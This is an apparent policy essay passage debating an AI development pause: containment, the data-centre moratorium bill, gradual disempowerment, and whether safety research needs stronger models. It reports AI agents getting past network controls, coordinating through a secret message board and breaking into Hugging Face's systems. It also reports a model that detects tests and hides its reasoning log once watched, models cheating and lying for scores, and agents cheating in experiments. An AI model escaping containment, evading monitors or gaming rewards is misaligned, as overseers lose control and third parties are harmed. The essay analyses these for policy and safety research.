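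- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm. Less restrictive alternatives make it more extraordinary still.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible. A limit on releases falls on the company that makes a tool, and on its honest users, when the culprit is a criminal.
- It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

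An intervention need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

They point out that nuclear nonproliferation took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It could be enforced, to the extent it was, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that adversaries can match the best models within months. They regard American export controls on chips as modest, but think a serious attempt to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would need control over open-weight models and even over paid access to capable ones. Those who favour extraordinary action should therefore say where they would stop, or demands for more government power will probably grow with each generation of models.

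The essay's cautionary example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors for itself and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the historical record is mixed, since Americans accepted more FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

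They propose the same approach to biological attacks as to cyberattacks. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. They say governments neglect such work because many agencies, legislators and local bodies would have to cooperate. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, and it is more satisfying because those companies created the risk. But if a government relies on restrictions alone, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could undo its defence.

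The essay deals mainly with limits on releasing models, and a pause on training only partly fits its three marks. A pause would be precautionary, but a law such as the Sanders–Casar bill would go through Congress, the normal process that the essay defends. The objection that restrictions burden the innocent applies much better to misuse than to loss of control. A company whose own agents break into someone else's computers is responsible for them in a way that the author of an encryption program is not responsible for a criminal who uses it.

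Resilience also depends on coordinating many agencies and funding long-term work, which Kapoor and Narayanan find the US government lacks the ability to do. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few extra months would help if schools and hospitals used them to repair their systems. But a pause on training is a poor way to gain that time, because attackers could keep using existing models. Delaying the release of a dangerous model would be more direct.

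### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of the claim that harm comes from use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models when the models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. A capable research model that existed only inside the company caused most of the trouble. The models had reduced safeguards, and their actions went against the goals of their assigned tasks.

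Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the attack at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes their 91-page analysis, which focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the public account of the preceding weeks rests largely on OpenAI's own report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

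Narayanan and Kapoor claim that risks are realised "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". If deployment means release to the public, the claim is false in this case, because outsiders were harmed by a model that no customer had used. The claim can still hold if deployment includes any time people give a model tools and set it to work. This reading has some merit, because the weights did nothing until OpenAI ran them on computers with enough connections to reach the outside world, and the test was in that sense a use of the model.

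But the wider reading of "use" removes much of the objection's appeal to opponents of a pause. LeCun wanted to regulate products and leave research alone. If a laboratory test counts as use, rules about use must also cover research done before any product exists. Regulating products may even lead to more such tests, because a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release will ask the company to test how well it can attack computers. Evaluators often relax safeguards for these tests, because they learn little about a model's ability to hack if it refuses every request to do so.

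The attack also shows that a model's power can depend partly on its capability. The agents obtained open internet access, which OpenAI had not given them, by exploiting flaws in the systems around them. People do decide how much power to give a model, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but a model that is good enough at breaking into computers can gain more.

Their account of how organisations treat unreliable AI is less convincing. The 2025 essay calls catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks it discusses, because research may yet show that the true risk is zero. It imagines a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and says that if the robot tried to steal them, its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. It also expects a system to prove itself in unimportant settings before anyone trusts it with important ones. At OpenAI, the behaviour behind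 the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), and the company had not stopped it. The test was also supposed to be the kind of unimportant setting the essay describes. The break-in shows that a leading company can see its models misbehave and carry on, though it was far from a catastrophe and does not show that the worst scenarios are likely.

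Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that the remedy is better containment. A section heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is OpenAI's own judgement about a hypothetical, but if it is correct, the company was monitoring the models its customers use more closely than its own experiments. OpenAI plans stricter network protections, closer confinement of running models, more monitoring and a centralised process for responding to incidents, none of which requires it to stop training.

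A training pause that began on 1 July would not have prevented the attack, because the model already existed and a rule against training does not forbid testing. A much earlier pause at the level of GPT-4 would have prevented both the attack and the development of every stronger model since. A higher limit might not have blocked the research model. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, so any limit on scale that allowed Sol would probably have allowed the research model too.

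But containment may not be enough. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A stronger barrier does not stop a model from trying to get past it. Axios also asks whether companies' test environments can keep up with models that are increasingly good at finding weaknesses. If they can't, slower development would give engineers time to catch up. The July attack is weak evidence for slowing development, because OpenAI had more than two months to stop the behaviour after it emerged and did not.

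A rule aimed at this kind of accident would set conditions for running a capable model with its safeguards reduced, whether or not the company planned to release it. Amodei's November plan is close to such a rule. It would require a company to assess the risks when it starts to train a frontier model or deploys one internally. But a test with safeguards reduced could take place without a required assessment unless the law counts it as internal deployment.

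## Speed of development and control over it

Some critics think the real problem with AI is that companies like OpenAI decide what to build and who profits from it. Better rules for dangerous tests would not change that. A few companies own the most capable models, and if they all slow down together, they will still own the most capable models a year later.

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, and Nathan Sanders call the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They suspect that the companies would rather fight over how fast they may build than over how schools, hospitals and law firms should use their products. They want regulation of AI by states, a tax on AI computation, and AI developed under public control as an alternative to the companies' models.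 None of these measures requires anyone to train models more slowly, though the tax might have that effect.

Slowing AI development does not in itself change who owns AI, but legislators can attach conditions about ownership and control to a pause. The most ambitious attempt to do so is a bill about data centres.

### The data-centre bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill on 25 March 2026. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) gave it little chance of advancing. In his office's announcement, Sanders objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy.

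The Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the United States, including projects already under way. A site counts if companies use it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure the following:

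- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains. This includes policies to prevent AI from displacing them and a way to share the companies' wealth with the public.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs. Communities can reject the ones that would affect them.

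The moratorium would end only when such a law expressly ended it, so Congress would judge whether its own law was good enough. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium. The conditions would therefore hold only as long as a majority wanted them.

The bill names an unusually wide range of harms, mostly in the words of industry leaders. It cites Amodei on the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, Larry Ellison of Oracle on constant surveillance, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". It also mentions a planned data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, she added sexual deepfakes and immigration authorities' use of AI to watch Americans, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center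 Moratorium Act* (2026).

The restriction is narrower than the list of harms. Companies could keep training and selling models with the data centres they already have. How much they could improve those models would depend partly on what counts as "upgrading", which the bill doesn't define. If it includes replacing old chips with faster ones, the moratorium would come close to freezing American computing power. If it doesn't, companies could add a good deal of computing power inside existing buildings.

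The conditions would give the public some control by letting a town refuse a building and a federal agency refuse a product, but neither could tell a company what to research. Because the approval rule applies before release, it would not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

### Stopping construction and gaining control

Holly Jean Buck, a University at Buffalo professor who writes about energy and AI, criticised the bill from the left in April 2026. In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, she grants that a pause is the intuitive answer to AI's rapid spread. But she argues that moratoria rely on the familiar methods of neighbourhood opposition, such as delaying projects with red tape, which can deprive AI of electricity without giving the public any oversight of how it develops. She also calls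 a moratorium a strategic blunder for the left that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth its supporters want to stop.

A shortage of data centres could have that effect. Companies that already own data centres would keep them, while a university or a new company would have to pay those companies higher rent.

Bread and Robots' *Are Data Center Moratoriums the Wrong Fight?*, a podcast conversation with Buck, describes her alternative as "pre-distributive politics" that works towards democratising technology. Pre-distribution means changing who owns and earns what before any taxes or benefits. For example, a government might take a stake in AI companies on the public's behalf instead of taxing their profits later. This addresses ownership more directly than the bill does. But it would also need legislation, and companies that can build freely have little reason to accept it.

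Aaron Regunberg takes the opposite side from Buck in Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026). He describes a moratorium as "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control, not as the end goal. On this view, a moratorium gives companies that need new data centres a reason to bargain, so Buck is right that it is not oversight but wrong to treat it as an alternative to oversight.

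Local campaigns have had less leverage than this suggests. After officials in Saline township, Michigan, rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued the town of 3,000 and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. Schneier and Sanders conclude from cases like this that opponents mostly defeat speculative projects that might never have been built. Developers can also move. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. This is one reason the institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants a national rule. A national moratorium would stop developers from moving elsewhere in the country, so local failures are only weak evidence against it.

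Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that at least 100 localities had approved pauses by July, and argues that these will work only if officials use the time to gather data and make companies more open. Estimates of the environmental effects vary greatly because researchers can't see the companies' figures. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would partly address this by requiring quarterly public reports on each data centre's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. But the reports wouldn't have to cover which models a company trains there or what those models can do, so officials would learn very little about the AI itself.

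### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it should restrain. Critics of AI companies worry about a form of it in which the leading firms ask for rules that their rivals can't afford to follow. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on evaluators and security, a company with tens of billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up might never train its first model.

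Amodei faced this charge after his September essay, which Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported. China's *Global Times* accused him of trying to hold the country back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's newsletter, *The Algorithmic Bridge*. Others thought the essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Schneier and Sanders had argued in July that Anthropic and OpenAI both profit from the idea that their products are powerful enough to be the world's most important problem.

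These are claims about motive, and the danger could be real whatever the motive is. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, point out that AI bosses may be trying to fool the public and AI may still kill everyone. Similarly, a locksmith who warns about burglary wants to sell locks, but that doesn't change the burglary rate.

Motive matters more when there is no independent data to check a claim against. Amodei's forecast of a swarm taking over the internet is a guess, so readers have good reason to ask what he gains by it. The attack on Hugging Face is documented, whatever anyone gains by mentioning it. Hinton, who doesn't run an AI company, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one. His view shows that the fear is not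 just a sales pitch, but it is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest, because Amodei called for safety regulation long before he could influence it. But an honest proposal can still shut out rivals, and a selfish company can support a good law, so whether a rule amounts to regulatory capture has to be judged by how it works.

A training limit's effect on the leading companies depends on where it is set. If it is just above their best models, they must stop there while weaker companies catch up. If it is far below those models, as PauseAI's GPT-4 threshold now is, companies that have already passed it keep products that newcomers are not allowed to match, unless those products must also be withdrawn. The moratorium on data centres would similarly favour existing owners.

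The law that Amodei proposed in his second essay, published on 30 November, could either reduce or protect the leading companies' advantage. The waiting period would at first mainly delay the leaders, since they are the ones who finish significantly more capable models. This counts against the charge that a pause would entrench them. But a smaller company that later reached the same level would have to meet the same safety standards with less money. A cap on compute would let others catch up if it were the same for every company, but would preserve the present order if it were based on each company's past spending.

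The companies' conduct would provide further evidence. If legislators exempted small developers from a costly rule, a company that wanted safety should keep supporting it, while one that wanted fewer competitors would probably lose interest. It would also be evidence of capture if company lawyers drafted the thresholds or if the agency drew most of its staff from the companies it supervised. The results after a few years would matter most. The case for capture would be strong if new entrants disappeared and the leaders' profits rose while accidents continued as before. There is no pacing law to examine yet, so the charge is a prediction. The timing of a share sale may be some evidence of motive, but it can't show that a rule shuts anyone out.

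### Losing influence while every system works

The bill's drafters and its critics on the left both fear what a few owners will do with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for people to lose control even if no owner is malicious and no AI disobeys.

One argument starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP. Workers spend much of that money, so companies make what people want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting or going on strike, but a strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need workers.

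Most people in a country could lose their influence even if AI did exactly what its owners asked. A haulage company might let an AI system plan its routes, then set its prices, then choose its suppliers, because competitors that already do this are cheaper. Its clerks would lose their jobs, and so would its drivers once the lorries drove themselves. The government would then collect less tax from wages and more from the profits of AI companies, so ministers would have less reason to care about schools and more reason to keep the companies happy. If people protested, automated police would contain them, with no human officers to refuse an order.

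Kulveit and colleagues argue that one change makes the next harder to resist. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against limits on it. A government could tax these companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. People might even become richer at first, but in the extreme case they could not afford food or land, which is why Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential risk.

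Their evidence is mostly historical analogy. They compare the future state to governments that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison is useful, but Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when the oil was discovered, and Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, which might change with AI. AI's modest effects on employment so far suggest that this process is not far advanced. They don't rule out the theory, which predicts serious effects only once AI can replace people across most kinds of work.

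The argument is also a problem for critics who want to change who owns AI. A publicly owned AI company might share its profits more fairly, but a government competing with other countries would still be tempted to replace its officials and soldiers with cheaper machines. Private owners may lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position.

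### What a pause would change

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A pause would interrupt that progress. If today's models can replace the haulage company's clerks but not its drivers or the police, a pause on training stronger models would let the drivers and the police keep their bargaining power while the pause lasted.

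A pause on training would not help clerks whose work is being handed to AI, because companies could keep installing existing models and would still face competitive pressure to do so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work against gradual loss of control has to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's economic needs are met. A training pause would achieve less the more existing models can already do.

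The condition for ending a pause also matters. Under the 2025 superintelligence statement, one condition is scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Scientists could reach that consensus about every system in the haulage story, since each is under its owner's control, and the story would still continue. PauseAI's demand for democratic control comes closer to addressing the problem, as do the data-centre bill's conditions on jobs and wealth. But by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, sharing the wealth would not be enough if it left citizens dependent on the state with no bargaining power.

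Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more profit a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get around it, and countries that accept the cost may fall behind those that don't. They say nobody has yet worked out better solutions, but that such limits may still be important steps towards them.

### Time for institutions to act

The best reply to critics who treat speed and control as rival concerns is that a society can't govern something before it has built the means to do so, and it may need a slowdown to build them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may develop and spread faster than regulators can adapt, and that people need time to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation. Sanders says Congress is "way behind" in understanding AI. Norway's history gives this reply some support, since its institutions were in place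 before the oil money arrived.

But time alone does not produce laws. More than three years after the 2023 letter, Ocasio-Cortez was still blaming AI's harms on the lack of federal legislation. A longer delay would also give companies more time to lobby. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that technology leaders are putting tens of millions of dollars into political groups to shape AI policy, far more than employee-led groups calling for stronger oversight can spend.

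A pause that lasts until Congress acts has an advantage over a six-month pause because it gives companies a reason to want a law. Companies can now keep building while Congress argues, so deadlock does them little harm. The data-centre bill would halt their construction until Congress passed a law. However, companies would also have a reason to press for the weakest law that would end the moratorium, and the bill could not prevent this because Congress itself would judge whether its law was sufficient.

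The length of a pause should also fit the work that officials need to do during it. Amodei's initial wait of roughly 60 to 90 days might be long enough for evaluators to examine one new model, but it is hardly long enough for a legislature to set up an agency or rewrite its tax system. New York's July 2026 order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. During that time the state's environmental department has to identify possible rules for operating such centres. A year may be enough for that, but the department's task doesn't cover what companies do with the AI they run there.

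## Whether safety research needs stronger models

Legislators are not the only people who could use extra time. Supporters of a pause also hope that researchers would use it to learn how to make AI safe. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in her 2023 essay "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" that a pause would do the reverse and hold that research back. Her argument runs like this:

1. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so making AI safe depends on feedback. Researchers observe how a model behaves, correct it and check again.
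2. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than the ones that already exist.
3. They would soon run out of useful things to learn from those models.
4. So a pause would stall the research it is meant to protect.

Few people dispute the first premise, and the second more or less describes a pause on training. Most of the disagreement is about the third. Belrose defends it by pointing to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and tried out ideas on toy programs. She thinks this work achieved very little, and she expected a pause to bring back the same "winter".

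She also thinks alignment and capability are almost inseparable. Her example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the answers they prefer. This made models better behaved and much more useful, so a strict rule against improving models might forbid safety work too.

The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because researchers then had nothing to test their ideas on. In a pause that began in 2023, they would have had GPT-4, and in one that began now, they would have far better models.

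### Access to a model's internals

Belrose was optimistic about alignment partly because researchers can inspect and edit everything inside an AI model, including every weight. Parents, by contrast, shape a child's values without seeing the child's neurons, and brain scanners show only coarse traces of what the neurons do.

Training makes use of this access. It repeatedly applies the rule

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* ∇*L*

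where *w* stands for the weights, *L* measures how badly the model does on the training examples, ∇*L* is the direction in which *L* rises fastest, and *η* is a small step size. Belrose argues that this procedure is almost impossible to trick, because the calculation takes in the whole network. A secret plan to kill people would not improve a model's score, so training would tend to remove it.

But *L* depends only on the model's outputs. Suppose one model is honest and a second is honest only when a grader would catch a lie. If graders catch every lie in the training examples, the two models get the same score, and the rule doesn't favour either. If graders miss some lies that earn good ratings, the rule favours the second. Belrose adds that training prefers simple solutions, and honesty may well be simpler than selective lying. But that is only a tendency, and it doesn't help when lying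 raises the score. Researchers can read a model's billions of weights, but they don't know what most of them do.

She wrote that people could already align GPT-4 "pretty well", and found it hard to imagine how it could be much more aligned. This was a reasonable view of a chatbot in 2023, but it is now out of date. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, reviewing cybersecurity incidents of its own, admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

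Paul Christiano, who helped invent the human-feedback method that Belrose praised, is even more pessimistic. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes "promising but partial" and thinks companies may have to slow down or stop.

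These failures undermine Belrose's optimism, but they partly support her argument about feedback. GPT-4 could not have run a long hacking operation, so researchers who had only GPT-4 would probably not have seen a model go wrong in this way. But the feedback came when a company's agents broke into somebody else's computers, which harmed a third party.

### What researchers could do in the meantime

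Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the leading labs do hardly any theoretical work on alignment. He has an interest in saying so, since he co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that plans to do a lot of it. But he gives an example of what people can learn without a stronger model, or any model.

Many plans for supervising very capable AI rely on models to check one another. In one version, two models debate a question and a person who doesn't know the answer decides who won. Supporters hope the honest side will usually win, because it can point out the other side's errors. Beth Barnes, then Irving's colleague at OpenAI, tested the idea on people. Two debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen them. Barnes found several ways to win dishonestly and changed the rules to stop them,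 but there was one she could not fix. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, and the judge had little reason to agree.

Irving says that nobody has a good solution to this problem yet, and that it could defeat other methods in which models supervise models. Researchers could work on it throughout a pause. Belrose would answer that theorists had years to produce results and failed. That is a fair warning, but there were few theorists, and they can now check their ideas against a record of how real models fail.

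Much about existing models is also still unexplained. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning it identified in its own models. Irving says he doesn't know how to tell a model that is really malicious from one that is playing a malicious role, or whether the distinction means anything.

If researchers did run out of things to learn, governments could end the pause and let developers train a somewhat stronger model. The pause would then only have delayed the research. Belrose doubts that ending it would go so smoothly. She expects a political fight over the decision, and fears a sudden jump in capability when developers start using the better chips that had built up during the pause.

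### Whether tests carry over to stronger models

Irving (2026) doubts that the feedback Belrose wants will arrive in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He uses the number to express how many basic disputes about AI remain open, without claiming that it is precise. He expects these disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course, and concludes that AI development should pause now.

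On 80,000 Hours he explained why he expects a "phase shift" when models surpass people. A Go program that trains only against a weak opponent learns moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. People who grade a model's work are in the opponent's position. While they understand the work better than the model does, good grades mostly reflect good work. Once they no longer understand it better, the model may learn whatever earns good grades from people who can't follow what it is doing. No current test covers that situation, because no model has reached it yet.

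There are already signs that tests work less well on stronger models. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave well only for the test. Developers also read the written log of a model's reasoning, but Astra wrote much less in this log after learning that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe. Belrose's argument depends on feedback, which is useful only if researchers can judge a model's behaviour accurately, and that seems to be getting harder.

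However, Irving's doubt also counts against relying on a pause to solve the problem. If behaviour changes when models surpass people, ten more years of tests on GPT-4 would not reveal the change either. He would rely instead on theory, and on small experiments designed to reproduce obstacles that researchers expect to meet later. Belrose would make each model only modestly stronger than the last, so that researchers can use well-tested older models to help align it. Such small steps work well if behaviour changes gradually, but if it changes abruptly at some level, even a small step past that level is dangerous.

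### AI models as safety researchers

Stronger models could help in another way, by doing the research themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a broader task. The agents had to find training methods that reduce ten common failures:

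| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Asserts under pressure something it knows to be false |
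| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure, starting from a literature survey that other agents had prepared. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A monitoring model rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the agents read one another's results before trying again. They repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

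The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the model's result before training, *s* is its result afterwards and 1 is a perfect result. A method that raised a model's result from 0.40 to 0.85 would score 0.75. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and took the geometric mean of the scores, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero for that failure.

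Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues then tried on models up to 4.7 times the size still worked. Some of the work supports Belrose's point about access to a model's internals. On sycophancy, for example, the agents adjusted the model's internal representations to produce better training examples.

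For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic compares the 85 per cent of the gap that Claude closed with the human methods' average of 20 per cent. But Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one. The people had a single attempt and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

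The check for other damage from the methods was also lenient. It would detect only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points or more in instruction-following scores. Those scores fell for all ten failures, in five cases by about 10 to 12 points. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, but none of the reported results came from these attempts.

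A larger limitation is that the agents need a test whose score they can improve, and nobody had one for the misbehaviour that surprised Anthropic's auditors. The study also does not cover research whose results people struggle to judge, such as supervising a model smarter than they are.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is close to what Belrose hoped for, although Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 to Opus's 158 on an index of general capability.

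The study is good evidence that more capable models can speed up some safety research. A halt in 2023 at the level of GPT-4 would have prevented anyone from building these agents. But a halt today would leave them available, and the small models the agents worked on would probably fall below any threshold it set. The main experiments all used Opus 4.8 as the researcher, so they don't show how much a stronger model would add.

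Stronger models also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Safety research could then move faster than it does now and still fall further behind capability research. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves. Christiano still wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets, so someone can expect to need AI's help and also want it to arrive more slowly.

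### Complete halts and staged advances

Belrose's argument is strongest against PauseAI's proposal for a complete halt until people know how to build stronger systems safely. If they can learn this only from stronger systems, they could never meet the condition for ending the halt. A six-month halt would do much less harm to research, because researchers have more than six months of work to do on existing models and unsolved theoretical problems. The proposed ban on superintelligence falls in between, because developers could keep building stronger models for researchers to study until the models came close to the forbidden level.

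The argument has little force against a slow, staged advance. Under Amodei's waiting period, researchers could examine each new model before the company used it to build the next, and the exceptions for safety work might also let them use it as a research assistant. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a slower plan from July 2026, whose six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They want to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of the single year they now expect it to take. Researchers would still get stronger models to learn from, with more time to study each. Belrose herself thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability, which gives her a reason to welcome smaller steps.

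## Which inputs a pause would restrict

Belrose fears that a pause would end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because chips and ideas would accumulate while nobody was allowed to train models with them. The size of that jump depends on which activities the pause still allows.

AI development depends on compute, data, research ideas and the work done by existing models, and a rule that restricts one of these inputs leaves the others unrestricted. If a government caps the size of training runs, a researcher can still find a method that needs a third of the compute. Companies that are forbidden to use their newest models for research can still open another data centre.

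### The size of an overhang

An *overhang* is unused capacity that builds up during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures it by how quickly leading labs could make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission. Others use the word differently, and *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggests defining it each time or avoiding it.

Researchers often multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get a single figure, *effective compute*. A company that doubles both has four times as much effective compute.

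Suppose a government caps training compute for two years. Meanwhile algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and the largest clusters of chips grow 2.5 times a year. When the cap goes, the effective compute available for one training run has grown by a factor of

3² × 2.5² = 9 × 6.25 ≈ 56.

The worry about overhang is that, once the cap ends, companies would make two years of progress in a single step. Without the cap, they would have made the same progress over those two years in several steps, with some time to study each model.

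Both growth rates are uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year, which would make the jump in the example about 170-fold or about 20-fold. Hardware has lately grown faster than the example assumes. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

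For any given pair of growth rates, though, the product is an upper bound. A cap on size would let companies keep training new models up to the cap, using better algorithms as they found them. The ninefold gain would then arrive gradually during the pause, and only the sixfold gain in hardware would be delayed until the end. A complete halt to training would delay both gains until then.

Investment would probably fall too. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, companies will likely build in steps, investing, releasing a product and looking at the returns before deciding whether to invest more. A company that can't train a larger model has less reason to order a larger cluster, although it may still want chips to serve its customers.

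Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this dependence. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, so a horizon that had doubled every six months would double every twelve. But a cap on single training runs would not restrict researchers' smaller experiments. The model also assumes that AI could not keep accelerating its own research without more chips.

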